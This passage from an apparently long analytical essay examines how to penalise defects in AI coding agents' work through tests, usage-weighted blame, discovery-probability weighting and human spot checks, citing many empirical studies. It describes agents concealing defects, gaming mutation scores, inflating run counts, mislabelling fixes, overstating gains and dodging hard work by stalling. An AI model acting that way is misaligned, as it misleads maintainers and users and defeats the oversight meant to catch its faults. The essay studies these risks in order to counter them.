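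Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they judged only 36% possibly or definitely relevant, but they accepted many others because these covered awkward cases. Equivalent mutants were common. In 93 of 381 mutants examined by hand, the model had only added a comment marking a bug and left the code unchanged. The model that checked for equivalence often missed these mutants because of the comments. Automatically removing the comments and discarding identical copies raised the share of equivalent mutants that the tool recognised from 47% to 96%.

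ACH's tests all pass on the current code. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call these hardening tests because they protect working behaviour against later changes. A catching test fails on a change that contains a fault. A hardening test can become a catching test if a later change breaks the behaviour it protects, but a generator that keeps only passing tests can never expose a fault in the change it is writing tests for. Harman and colleagues call this the "Regression Only Trap".

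The distinction is crucial for a coding agent's work. Maintainers need to know whether the agent's latest change is faulty, but a hardening test written from that change checks whether a later change alters the code's behaviour.

Meta's second deployment targets the current change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for finding tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. The first treats the new version as a mutant of the old and asks a language model for a test that distinguishes them. The second asks the model what the change is meant to achieve and how an attempt might go wrong. It then builds each possible mistake as a mutant of the old code, writes tests to kill these mutants, and runs the tests on the real change.

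The method that took the change's purpose into account produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% for the simpler method. Generators that were not given the change reached 3.6% at best. A failing test shows only that the behaviour has changed, which may have been the intention, so the team asked 41 engineers about the results. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production.

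This is good evidence that tests can catch important faults before a merge, but it does not show what share of faults they catch. The method also cannot check entirely new behaviour, because each test must pass on the old version. This limitation matters for agents. The shop had no currency conversion before the agent's change, so no test of the new error handler could have passed on the old code, and the method would have missed the silent fallback. To catch it, someone would have had to write a test from the original request.

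### Tests that protect a fault

Generated tests can also make a hidden fault harder to remove, because they make it look like a requirement. If a language model writes a test from the shop's silent fallback, the test may assert that a 100-euro jacket should cost 100 dollars during an outage, and the faulty code will pass.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past pull requests from three scientific software projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and injected faults that the projects' own tests missed but that some test could catch. They then gave a language model the old code and the faulty new code, and had it write tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8–17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they enforced the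 fault. Only 2.4–4.8% did the opposite and revealed it. Ordinary test generators would have discarded even these, because they keep only tests that pass on the code they are given.

Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83–91% still did so after several later changes. When Charoosaei and colleagues combined faults from many pull requests in one codebase, the developers' own tests detected only 14–30% of them. The injected faults were mutants, so the rates for real bugs may differ.

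For a penalty based on traced defects, such a test is worse than a missing one. When a maintainer eventually corrects the fallback, the generated test fails, and the maintainer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. That delay makes a concealed defect more likely to outlast the attribution window. A high mutation score does not guard against such tests. If a mutant changes the fallback rate from 1 to 2, the test that expects 100 dollars will fail and kill the mutant, even though the test itself is wrong.

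The remedy is to take the expected result from the request rather than the code, and to keep failing tests until someone has explained why they fail. For the shop, the request was to show prices in the customer's currency, which can't reasonably mean treating 100 euros as equal to 100 dollars. Vague requests will leave some cases that only a person can decide.

### False alarms and computing costs

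Catching tests raise many false alarms. In Meta's trial, 33 of the 41 messages did not lead to a confirmed bug. Engineers said they could dismiss a message about an intended change within a few minutes, and automatic filters had reduced the number of results needing human review by about 70%. Becker and colleagues reasonably conclude that the burden on engineers was negligible at this scale. A company that sent such a message for every change by a fleet of agents would use far more of its engineers' time.

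A false alarm could do more harm in training. If the reward function counted every failing test as a defect, it would penalise intended changes in behaviour, which are the purpose of much valuable work. An agent would then learn to change as little as possible. A failing test should therefore prompt a repair or an explanation, and affect the reward only after someone has confirmed a bug.

Running the tests also takes a lot of computing. Google's comparison of mutants with 1,502 real bugs needed over 33 million runs of groups of tests, and the company considers it infeasible to test every possible mutant in its code. Meta generates its catching tests overnight, on spare machines, and only for changes that a risk model has flagged. This keeps the computing manageable, but selecting changes by risk, like a risk-weighted audit, gives the agent a reason to make its changes look safe.

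### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the tests weak. This happens even without a motive to hide anything: GPT-5.4 wrote a test for the mail function that still passed when the function did nothing but return 0. Mutation testing exposes this kind of weakness directly, since replacing a function's body is one of the simplest mutations.

The problem is more serious if the agent can see every test that its code will face. Kiele and colleagues gave five language models short programming problems, each with a correct solution and basic tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether each bug was real. On two standard collections of problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of the mutants passed the basic tests and failed a hidden one. The figures were 12.2% and 23.0% when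 the models could not see the basic tests, and 4.4% and 5.7% for a traditional tool that follows fixed rules.

This technique is valuable to testers because nearly every mutant exposes a real gap in the tests. But it also means that a model shown the tests can usually write faulty code that passes them. The models had instructions to do so, the functions were small, and some had as few as three basic tests, so the result doesn't show that a coding agent would do this unprompted in a large project. It is still a strong reason to keep some tests hidden from the agent.

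An agent rewarded for its mutation score might game it. It could write tests that repeat the code's internal details, which kill many mutants but break whenever anyone reorganises the code. It could also put logic where the tool makes no mutants. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* reports that Google's engineers did not write narrow tests just to kill mutants, and that reviewers would have objected if they had, but those engineers were not being trained to maximise the score. A separate system should therefore create the mutants and the final tests after the agent submits its change, and the score should guide testers without entering the agent's reward.

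### What tests do to the incentive

In the running example, a risky change contains a defect with probability 0.2 if made openly and 0.3 if concealed. Suppose tests before the merge catch 60% of defects in the open change and 80% in the concealed one, and the agent repairs the defects they catch without penalty. The rate is higher for concealed defects because the tests concentrate on error handlers and other rarely executed code. Both percentages are assumptions, as none of the studies above measured such a rate.

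The chance of a defect at the merge falls to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the open change and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the concealed one. Users' reports still expose half of the open defects that remain and a tenth of the concealed ones, so the rewards are

open: 1 − 5 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.80

concealed: 1 − 5 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.97

| Change | Reward without tests | Reward with tests | Unfound defects without tests | Unfound defects with tests |
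|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, done openly | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Risky, concealed | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.054 |

Tests benefit the software's users by cutting undetected defects per concealed change by four-fifths, from 0.27 to 0.054. They also reduce the agent's disadvantage from doing risky work. The open change now earns 0.20 less than the safe one, rather than 0.50 less, whereas audits widened that gap.

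But an agent that conceals defects still earns 0.17 more than one that leaves them open, because repairs without penalty help both agents. If the tests catch 80% of concealed defects, they would have to catch 94% of open ones for the two changes to earn the same.

Audits alone do not solve this. Even if they found every remaining defect, the concealed change would earn 0.70 and the open one 0.60, because the concealed change now has fewer defects when it merges. The extra penalty for concealment also deters less, because the tests leave fewer concealed defects for an examiner to find. If 30% of changes were audited, that penalty would have to be nearly 11 for the open change to earn more, compared with slightly above 2 without the tests.

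A better option is to penalise concealment that the tests expose before the merge, without penalising honest mistakes that the agent then repairs. The tests expose a defect in 24% of concealed changes, so a penalty slightly above 0.7 is enough to make concealment less rewarding than openness. A penalty of 1 lowers the reward for a concealed change to 0.73, compared with 0.80 for an open one. Someone must still judge whether the agent hid the problem, but that judgement can be far from perfect. If examiners recognised every concealed defect, they could wrongly label up to 58% of honest defects as concealed before concealment again earned the higher reward.

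## The case for adjusting blame by how much the code is used

Audits and tests uncover more defects, while adjusting blame by usage changes the penalty for each defect found. If a function runs a million times a month, somebody has probably run into any fault it has, but a function that runs ten times a month can have a serious fault that nobody has reported. If the penalty depends only on the number of reported defects, an agent scores better for working on code that few people use, even if its work there is worse.

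In *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric*, Dey and Mockus (2020) used Google Analytics to compare crashes and use across releases of two mobile apps made by Avaya, a telecommunications company. The number of new users was the main factor behind the number of crashes. Crashes rose almost exactly in proportion to new users in the Android app, and faster than that in the iOS app. They also studied 520 packages from NPM, a public collection of JavaScript code, and found that packages with more downloads had more reported issues, even after allowing for the complexity of their code. A release that nobody uses never crashes, however bad it is, and Dey and Mockus warn that a company that ignores usage may reward developers for working on unpopular products.

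### Failures per run

Exposure is how much a piece of code has been run, and so how many chances a defect has had to show. Calendar time is the easiest way to measure it, but a count of executions measures it more directly. Suppose the currency shop merged two of the agent's functions 90 days ago. The function that converts prices has run 1,000,000 times and failed 4 times. The function that refunds gift vouchers has run 200 times and never failed. The refund function looks better if exposure is measured in calendar time, which is the same for both, but the price function has had 5,000 times as many chances to fail.

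The standard model for counts like these is Poisson regression, which assumes that failures happen independently and at a constant rate per run. With *n* runs, it takes the form

log(expected failures) = log(*n*) + *a* + *b* × (a feature of the change)

The term log(*n*) is called an exposure offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the runs doubles the expected failures, and the rest of the equation describes the failure rate per run. If the feature is 1 for an agent's change and 0 for a person's, then e to the power *b* is the agent's failure rate per run divided by the person's.

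The price function fails an estimated 4 times per million runs. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on so few failures, but its 95% interval is about 1 to 10 per million, so the function very probably fails less than once in 100,000 runs.

The refund function's estimated failure rate is zero, but its 200 clean runs are weak evidence that it is reliable. If the function fails with probability *q* on each run, the chance of 200 clean runs is (1 − *q*)²⁰⁰, which is still 5% when *q* is about 0.015. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the function could therefore fail in up to about 1.5% of runs. That upper limit is more than a thousand times the price function's, and lowering it to 10 per million would take about 300,000 clean runs.

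A scoring system can allow for this by starting every function at a typical failure rate and adjusting that rate as the function runs. If the shop's typical function fails once in 10,000 runs, the system adds one failure and 10,000 runs to each function's record. The price function then has 5 failures in 1,010,000 runs, or about 5 per million. The refund function has 1 in 10,200, or about 98 per million, barely better than the starting rate of 100. The agent gets credit for code that has run many times with few failures, and almost no credit or blame for code that has hardly run.

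Small defect counts make rates unreliable even for whole products. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) reports 0.089 post-release defects per thousand lines for a program of 22,444 lines. The paper treats this figure as descriptive because it is based on only two defects. By the same kind of calculation, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.32. Because the rate is measured per line of code, it also can't show whether the program was good or merely little used.

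### Use as companies measure it

A textbook chapter published by InformIT gives two common measures of a product's intrinsic quality, defect density and mean time to failure. Only mean time to failure takes use into account. The choice of measure can change how good a product appears. In *Interval Quality*, Mockus and Weiss (2008) measured the probability that a customer would see a failure within a set interval after a release. Surprisingly, across six releases of a major telecommunications system, this probability tended to be lower when defect density was higher, so defect density was a poor guide to what customers experienced.

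Cisco adopted software defects per million hours of use per month as its main measure of customer experience, according to *Predicting Field Reliability* (Rotella, Chulani and Goyal, 2015). A bug that ten customers run into counts ten times. Cisco used the measure to set yearly goals for 120 product families in 2015, and found that it correlated highly with customer satisfaction in its annual survey.

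Both measures describe whole releases, and the Cisco releases in one of the analyses averaged about 350,000 new or modified lines. Scoring a single change is harder because it requires a counter on each function and a way to connect each failure to the change that caused it.

Adjusting blame by usage also requires a sensible unit of use. Dey and Mockus found no direct link between crashes and how often or how long each person used the app. The number of new users mattered instead, probably because different people use different devices and enter different things. If so, a million runs on one customer's account may test a function less thoroughly than 10,000 runs by 10,000 customers.

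Failures may not rise in proportion to use. In the iOS app, crashes rose with the number of new users to the power 1.6, so doubling the users would roughly triple the crashes. Dividing crashes by users would then make a release with twice the users look about 50% worse. A team can check this by estimating the coefficient of log(*n*) from its own data before fixing it at 1.

### Counting the defects nobody found

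Counting defects per run gives a fairer picture of code that has run. But to remove the incentive to conceal defects, the penalty also has to account for those that nobody found. A team can achieve this, on average, by dividing each penalty by the probability that the defect would be found, which is the same inverse-propensity weighting that corrects a risk-weighted audit.

In the running example, 100 concealed changes contain 30 defects, of which people find 3. The chance of finding each defect was 1 in 10, so each one found counts as 10, and the total comes to the correct 30. In general, if *c* is the ordinary penalty, *d* the chance of a defect and *p* the chance of finding it, the expected penalty without weighting is *c* × *d* × *p*. With weighting it is

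(*c* / *p*) × *d* × *p* = *c* × *d*

The chance of discovery cancels out, so the agent gains nothing on average by lowering it.

| Change | Chance of a defect | Chance of finding it | Penalty when found | Expected reward, unweighted | Expected reward, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Risky, done openly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Risky, concealed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.85 | −0.50 |

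These are the rewards the agent would earn if someone found every defect, but without anyone having to find them. An open change now earns more than a concealed one, whatever the size of the ordinary penalty. If that penalty is 1 instead of 5, the open change earns 0.80 and the concealed one 0.70, while the safe change still earns the most. A team can therefore reduce the penalty to discourage risky work less without rewarding concealment over openness.

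This correction adds noise because people find a defect in only 3% of concealed changes, and each defect they find carries a penalty of 50. In 50 concealed changes, there is a 22% chance that nobody finds a defect, in which case the agent earns the full reward for every change. To measure the gap of 0.50 between open and concealed changes with a standard error of half that size, a team would need about 1,300 changes of each kind. It would need about 150 if people found every defect.

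Capping the largest penalties reduces the noise but also weakens the correction. With a cap of 20, the concealed change earns 0.40 and the open one still earns 0.00. With any cap below about 33, the concealed change again earns more than the open one.

### Estimating the chance of discovery

The calculation assumes that the team knows *p*, which can't be worked out from the number of runs alone. If a defect makes a fraction *q* of runs fail, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a defect that causes a failure once in 1,000 runs, this chance is 18% after 200 runs and almost 100% after a million. For one that causes a failure once in 10,000 runs, it is only 2% after 200. After 200 runs, the right weight for the refund function would therefore be about 5.5 for the first defect and 50 for the second, but nobody knows in advance how often an unknown defect causes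 failures.

A failure also has to be noticed to count against the code. The shop's silent fallback gave a wrong price on every run, but customers might never complain. Counting its runs would then make its clean record look reassuring.

A better way to estimate *p* is to audit a random sample of changes just as their attribution windows close, and measure what fraction of the defects found had already led to a penalty. If users' reports had already led to penalties for one in ten of the defects found in error handlers, *p* for error handlers is about 0.1. This estimate accounts for every step from running the code to tracing the fault, but it is too high to the extent that auditors miss the same defects as users.

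Overestimating how many concealed defects people find brings back the incentive to conceal. If the team thinks people find 20% of them when they really find 10%, it sets the penalty at 25 instead of 50. The concealed change then earns 0.25, more than the open one. In this example, the estimate has to stay below 15% for the open change to earn more.

### Code that never runs

No weight can correct for a defect that has no chance of discovery. If a disaster-recovery routine never runs during the attribution window, no user can report a fault in it, so there is no penalty to increase. In this case *p* is zero, and the formula divides by zero. An agent that moved a concealed defect there would earn the full reward of 1, the same as for a safe change. The same is true of a fault that can appear only after the window closes, such as a mistake in handling the next leap year.

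Withholding the reward until the code has run a certain number of times would close this gap, but it would also discourage useful work. Recovery code is valuable because it is ready for a rare event, and an agent that had to wait years for its reward would have little reason to write it.

It is better to find the defect another way, by running the routine in tests before the merge or by auditing changes at random afterwards. Audits also make the weighting less noisy. If examiners audit 30% of changes and find 80% of the defects in them, as in the earlier case, a defect in code that never runs has a 24% chance of discovery and carries a penalty of about 21 when found. For the ordinary concealed change, the chance of discovery rises from 10% to 31.6%, so the agent receives a penalty of about 16 on 9.5% of changes, instead of a penalty of 50 on 3%. The average rewards remain 0.00 and −0.50,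 but a team now needs only about 460 changes of each kind to measure the gap as precisely as before.

### Exposure that the agent can influence

An agent that writes code can also affect how often that code runs. For example, it could add a health check that calls the price function once a second with an easy input. Over 90 days, that would add almost 7.8 million runs and cut the recorded failure rate from 4 per million to less than 0.5, without fixing anything. Training could favour such calls even if the agent didn't add them deliberately to lower the rate.

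The solution is to measure exposure independently of the agent. A monitoring system outside the repository can count requests from real customers and ignore calls that the program makes to itself. For existing code, the team can use traffic from before the change. Both options have drawbacks. Google Analytics, which Dey and Mockus used, requires developers to add tracking code to the app, and an agent with permission to edit the app could also edit the tracking code.

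Even if use is counted accurately, the agent can still put code where it seldom runs. Dey and Mockus expect use to be independent of how developers build a product, which is reasonable for a finished app whose users take no part in its development. An agent, however, can decide whether logic goes on the main path or in a fallback. Weighting handles this well as long as the chance of discovery is above zero and correctly estimated, because the penalty is proportionally larger for less visible code. Independent measurement is a good answer to inflated counts, but audits are also needed for code that never runs.

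A rate per run can also understate harm. A fault that hits ten customers in a million has a very low rate, but it overcharges ten people. An agent penalised in proportion to that rate would have little reason to be careful with the shop's busiest code. Weighting by the chance of discovery avoids this, because people almost certainly find a frequent failure in busy code, so the agent still gets the full penalty of 5. Failures per run are useful for comparing code quality, but they are a poor penalty by themselves.

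### Tracing a fix to the wrong change

All of these calculations start from a defect that somebody has traced to a change, and the trace is often wrong. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* collects earlier measurements of the problem. Looking up the last commit that touched a line identifies the right commit for 75–91% of the code's words and symbols. Tracking each word and symbol separately raises that to 94.5–99.2%. Switching the method for comparing two versions of a file changes the output of SZZ, the standard tracing algorithm, for 6–13% of bug fixes. Up to 15% of bug fixes also contain unrelated edits, so a trace can lead to code that wasn't defective.

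Cruder methods are much less accurate. *Who Finishes the Job?* looked for later fixes that edited the same file as an agent's pull request, and found one within 30 days for 22.9% of 4,505 merged pull requests. The share fell to 4.5% after people and a language model checked whether each fix corrected the earlier change. About four in five penalties based on the shared file alone would therefore have been unjustified.

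Weighting makes tracing errors more harmful. Suppose tracing wrongly attributes defects to 1% of clean changes. An ordinary penalty of 5 then takes an average of 0.05 from the reward for each clean change. A penalty of 50 for rarely executed code takes an average of 0.50, which is half the reward a good error handler should earn. The agent would learn to avoid error handlers, where careful work can prevent some of the worst failures. A person should therefore confirm the trace before a heavily weighted penalty applies, and there would be few enough of these penalties to check each one.

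The agent may also write the fixes that are used as evidence against it. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that the agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. An agent that loses reward whenever someone traces a fix to its work has a reason to label the fix a clean-up or not make it at all.

Automatic classifiers may not detect this. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tested three language models that sorted commits by purpose. They agreed with human judges about as well with the commit message alone as with both the message and the code, which suggests that they depend heavily on the message. An honest message led to the right label in that study, but the agents were not penalized for honesty. Reducing the penalty when an agent promptly reports and repairs its own defect would give it a reason to keep its messages accurate.

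### The fate of agents' code after the merge

Several studies have compared how agents' and people's code fares after it is merged. They have to account for how long ago each change was merged, since recent code has had little time to fail. If a change had not failed when observation ended, statisticians call its record censored, because nobody knows whether it failed later.

Suppose every change by two agents has a 0.1% chance of being reverted each day. If one agent's changes are 90 days old, maintainers will have reverted about 8.6% of them. If the other agent's changes are only ten days old, the figure will be about 1%, and that agent will look more than eight times better. The same error occurs when a reward function counts a change as clean before the attribution window has closed.

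A hazard ratio removes this distortion. It compares the rates at which an event happens in two groups, counting only the code that is still unaffected and under observation at each age. In the example the hazard ratio is 1, which correctly indicates no difference. A ratio of 1.5 would mean a 50% higher rate. The calculation usually measures age in days, but it would work equally well with the number of runs.

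Xia and Miller (2026, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*) followed the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. At the end, 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of people's were unchanged, but agents' lines tended to be newer, so they had less time to change. Comparing code of the same age within the same project showed no clear difference in how soon the lines changed (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45).

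Most changes to code are not repairs, but the paper did find a difference for repairs. It estimates that the rate of corrective maintenance is 49% higher for agents' code than for people's, based on a hazard ratio for corrective changes. The estimate is 46% in a model that also allows for lines that a different kind of edit removed before anyone could correct them. Both estimates are uncertain, and the intervals for the ratios run from just above 1 to about 2.1. The absolute gap is small, since after 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

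Other studies disagree about whether agents' code needs more repair. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix, compared with people's pull requests in the same projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in Python projects. Agents were about as likely as people to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant.

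Whether agents' code is reverted more often than people's also depends on the agent. Kraishan compared reverts over 90 days and found rates of 12.5% for GitHub Copilot, 11.4% for Cursor and 10.5% for Claude Code, none distinguishable from the 11.5% for people. Only Codex and Devin clearly differed from people; Codex had fewer reverts and Devin had more.

His figures for later edits show how much the denominator matters. Claude Code had only negligibly fewer follow-up commits than people. Per 100 changed lines, however, the median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's. A penalty per changed line would therefore reward an agent for making bigger changes.

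*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* examined this dependence on method by analysing one collection of 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Of the 44 analyses of agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, 24 found that the agents' code lasted longer than people's, 19 found no difference and one found that it was modified sooner. Of the 44 analyses of Devin, 40 found no difference.

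That near-agreement on Devin depended on the 44 analyses allowing for the fact that lines in the same project often change together. When the researchers instead treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects, rather than 3, found that Devin's code was modified sooner.

The weight given to each change matters too. *Will It Survive?* gives an example with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody soon reformats, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code modified is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. The choice of weighting also changed Devin's result, because a single pull request held 41.7% of its lines. Its hazard ratio was 0.90 when weighted by line and 1.19 when weighted by pull request.

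Xia and Miller's finding about repairs was also sensitive to method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* repeated their design on its own data and found a hazard ratio for corrective changes of 0.68 when corrective commits were identified by keywords, and 1.37 when they were identified by language models. Neither result was statistically significant. A reward based on such a measure would train the agent partly on how the classifier labels commits.

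None of these studies measured how often the code ran. They used repository histories, which record edits but not executions, so they measured exposure in calendar time. Xia and Miller did use a Poisson model with an exposure offset, but only for warnings from automatic code scanners, and the exposure was the number of changed lines. They also suggest that agents tend to work in different parts of a project from people. If those parts run less often, agents' defects will take longer to appear and the comparisons will make agents look better than they are, while the bias will be reversed if those parts run more often.

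Xia and Miller also found that agents' code changed sooner, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed merges went with an increase of about 6% in the hazard ratio, which covers all later changes to the code, not only repairs. The evidence is weak because the interval barely excludes no effect, and all six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also differ in ways the model left out, so the result does not establish that more review would have prevented the extra changes.

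## The case for spot checks by human reviewers

Audits, tests and usage adjustments all concern defects, but an agent can have a clean defect record while avoiding difficult work or making changes nobody needed. A spot check is a short human review of a sample of the agent's work, lighter than a deep audit. In 20 minutes, a reviewer can compare a change with the request and judge whether the change was worth making, whether the agent disclosed the risks, and whether it avoided the hard part. That isn't enough time to examine every branch of the code.

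### Judgements that a defect count cannot supply

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 attempts by six coding agents to make open-source software faster. In one, Copilot postponed loading some heavy code until the program received its first INIT command, and reported that loading time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still do the same work slightly later. In another, Copilot changed ten files to cache a game renderer's lookups. When a reviewer asked what this saved in practice, Copilot conceded that the gains were much smaller than it had first claimed. A third attempt added a caching service to a project that already had caching built in, as its maintainer pointed out.

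All three pull requests were closed without a merge. The projects would have gained little from the code even if it had been free of defects. If someone had merged these changes, a reward based only on reverts and bugs would have scored them as highly as any other clean merge.

Tests also let through code that maintainers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects judged 296 AI-written pull requests. They could object to broken functionality, damage to other code or poor quality. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests.

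### A workable scheme

The sample should come from all the tasks the agent received. An agent that declines a task or keeps asking questions leaves nothing to merge, so a sample of merged changes would have missed Composer's habit of asking questions to put off risky edits. A program outside the agent's control should pick, for example, one finished task in five, whatever the outcome.

The reviewer gets the request, the change and the agent's description of it, and has a fixed limit of 20 minutes. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment on code review, allowed up to ten minutes for files averaging 77 lines. Agents' changes can be much longer, with a median of 495 lines for Claude Code in Kraishan's study. If the time runs out, the reviewer should record that they could not judge the change and pass it on for a deep audit, because approving it by default would reward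 the agent for making its changes long.

The form has separate scores for value, disclosure and evasion, each from 0 to 2. Suppose the currency shop asks the agent to move voucher refunds to a new payment provider.

| What the agent did | Value | Disclosure | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the refunds and warned that it could not test partial ones | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Moved the refunds, but reports success to the customer even when one fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
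| Renamed the old functions and openly left the move for later | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A single overall mark might rate the last two about equally, although one agent concealed a problem and the other avoided the work.

The form also needs a space for concerns, separate from the verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude models reviewed patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews had named the defect. Human reviewers may also mention a problem and then approve the patch anyway, and a team that records only verdicts would lose the warning.

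A second reader repeats one check in five without seeing the first reader's answers, because individual verdicts are noisy. When METR showed its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%.

Having two reviewers read the same changes also gives a rough estimate of how many defects reviewers miss. If each finds 20 defects and eight are the same, each has found 40% of the other's defects. If they find defects independently, each catches about 40% of all the defects, so there are about 50 in total. But reviewers tend to notice the same easy defects, which makes this estimate of their detection rate too high.

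A team can measure how many defects reviewers catch by planting some, because it then knows how many there are to find. Someone adds a realistic defect to a copy of a change, sends the copy for a spot check, and makes sure it never reaches users. If reviewers find 40 of 100 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 30% to 50%. The planted defects should resemble the ones that worry the team, such as errors the program suppresses, or the measured rate will be too high.

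At 1,000 tasks a month, this scheme needs 200 first readings and 40 second readings, which take 80 hours in total, plus time for the planted defects. Deep audits of 300 changes would take 1,200 hours at half a working day each.

### What reviewers find and miss

Reviewers seem to be weakest at finding the serious defects that would matter most here. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) classified 570 review comments at Microsoft. Developers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only 78 comments (14%) concerned a defect. Most of those were about small logic errors, and just three were about faulty error handling. Because these figures count comments, they don't show what fraction of the defects the reviewers caught, but they suggest that reviewers reading quickly would often miss a fault in an error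 handler.

Spot checks should go to people who know the part of the program being checked. In a survey of 873 developers for the same study, 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four short pieces of code. Three of the pieces had two to four planted bugs each. Some engineers left no comment even on these, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

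The experiment mainly tested how labels affect reviewers' ratings. Telling reviewers that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, but they rated identical code higher when its author was labelled a principal engineer rather than a junior one. The AI label described a person using a tool, and almost all the reviewers used AI themselves, so the result may not hold for agents that work alone.

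Developers say they are stricter with agents. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, in which 61.1% required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for people's. When still in doubt about a change, 43.9% would block it if it was AI-written, compared with 19.4% if a person wrote it.

Reviewers may be less strict in practice. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. An agent trained on reviewers' verdicts could therefore benefit from writing complicated code. Letting reviewers record "could not judge" removes some of that benefit.

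We found no controlled study that measures the share of defects people catch in whole pull requests by coding agents. The calculations below therefore assume a 40% detection rate, which a team should replace with the rate it measures using planted defects.

Language models could take over part of the search for defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a merge and 64.2% of those that people had found only afterwards. The test could include only bugs that somebody eventually found, and AI reviewers did worse on large or mixed changes, but the 64.2% figure suggests that models can catch many faults that people miss. It makes sense to use tests and models for most of the defect search, and people's limited time to check the value of changes, what agents disclose, and whether they are evading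 penalties.

### Why the merge decision is a poor substitute

Spot checks by human reviewers can add scrutiny because the person who merges a change may not have examined it closely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 57.63% had reviews only from other agents. This doesn't prove that no human read the changes, since maintainers may read them without commenting.

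Qi and colleagues found that a repository's past merge rate for agent pull requests was a better predictor of whether maintainers merged a performance fix than the evidence for that fix was. Maintainers merged 33% of the fixes in repositories where they had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, and 84% where they had merged more than 90%. Merge rates did not differ detectably between fixes that changed tests (55%) and those that did not (58%). Rejected fixes included measurements of the speed-up slightly more often than merged ones did.

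These are associations, and a good record can be a sensible reason for trust. Part of the pattern comes from people merging the work of agents they run themselves. Of 306 such merges, 209 happened within an hour, and almost all of those had no written comment. One owner took four minutes to merge a 19-line Codex fix meant to stop an audio display from recalculating its data. The new code never filled in the field it relied on, so the program still recalculated the data every time. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes reading the fix would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

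Pull request history can also make good work look bad. Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, received no approval, and closed the pull request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged fixes to see whether they worked. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower, and 14 changed its behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. The sample favoured small fixes that were easy to run, so these rates may not hold more widely. The researchers found the changed behaviour by generating tests, and a reviewer reading the code might have missed much of it.

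A spot check can avoid the influence of reputation if the reviewer doesn't see the agent's name, its record or the merge decision. A language model's judgements in the same study suggest that the content of a change contains useful evidence. The model compared 40 pairs of fixes, each pair by the same agent in the same repository, without being told which fix had been merged and which rejected. It preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs. But these public pull requests may have been in the model's training data, and people reading quickly might not do as well.

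### Reviewers can be persuaded

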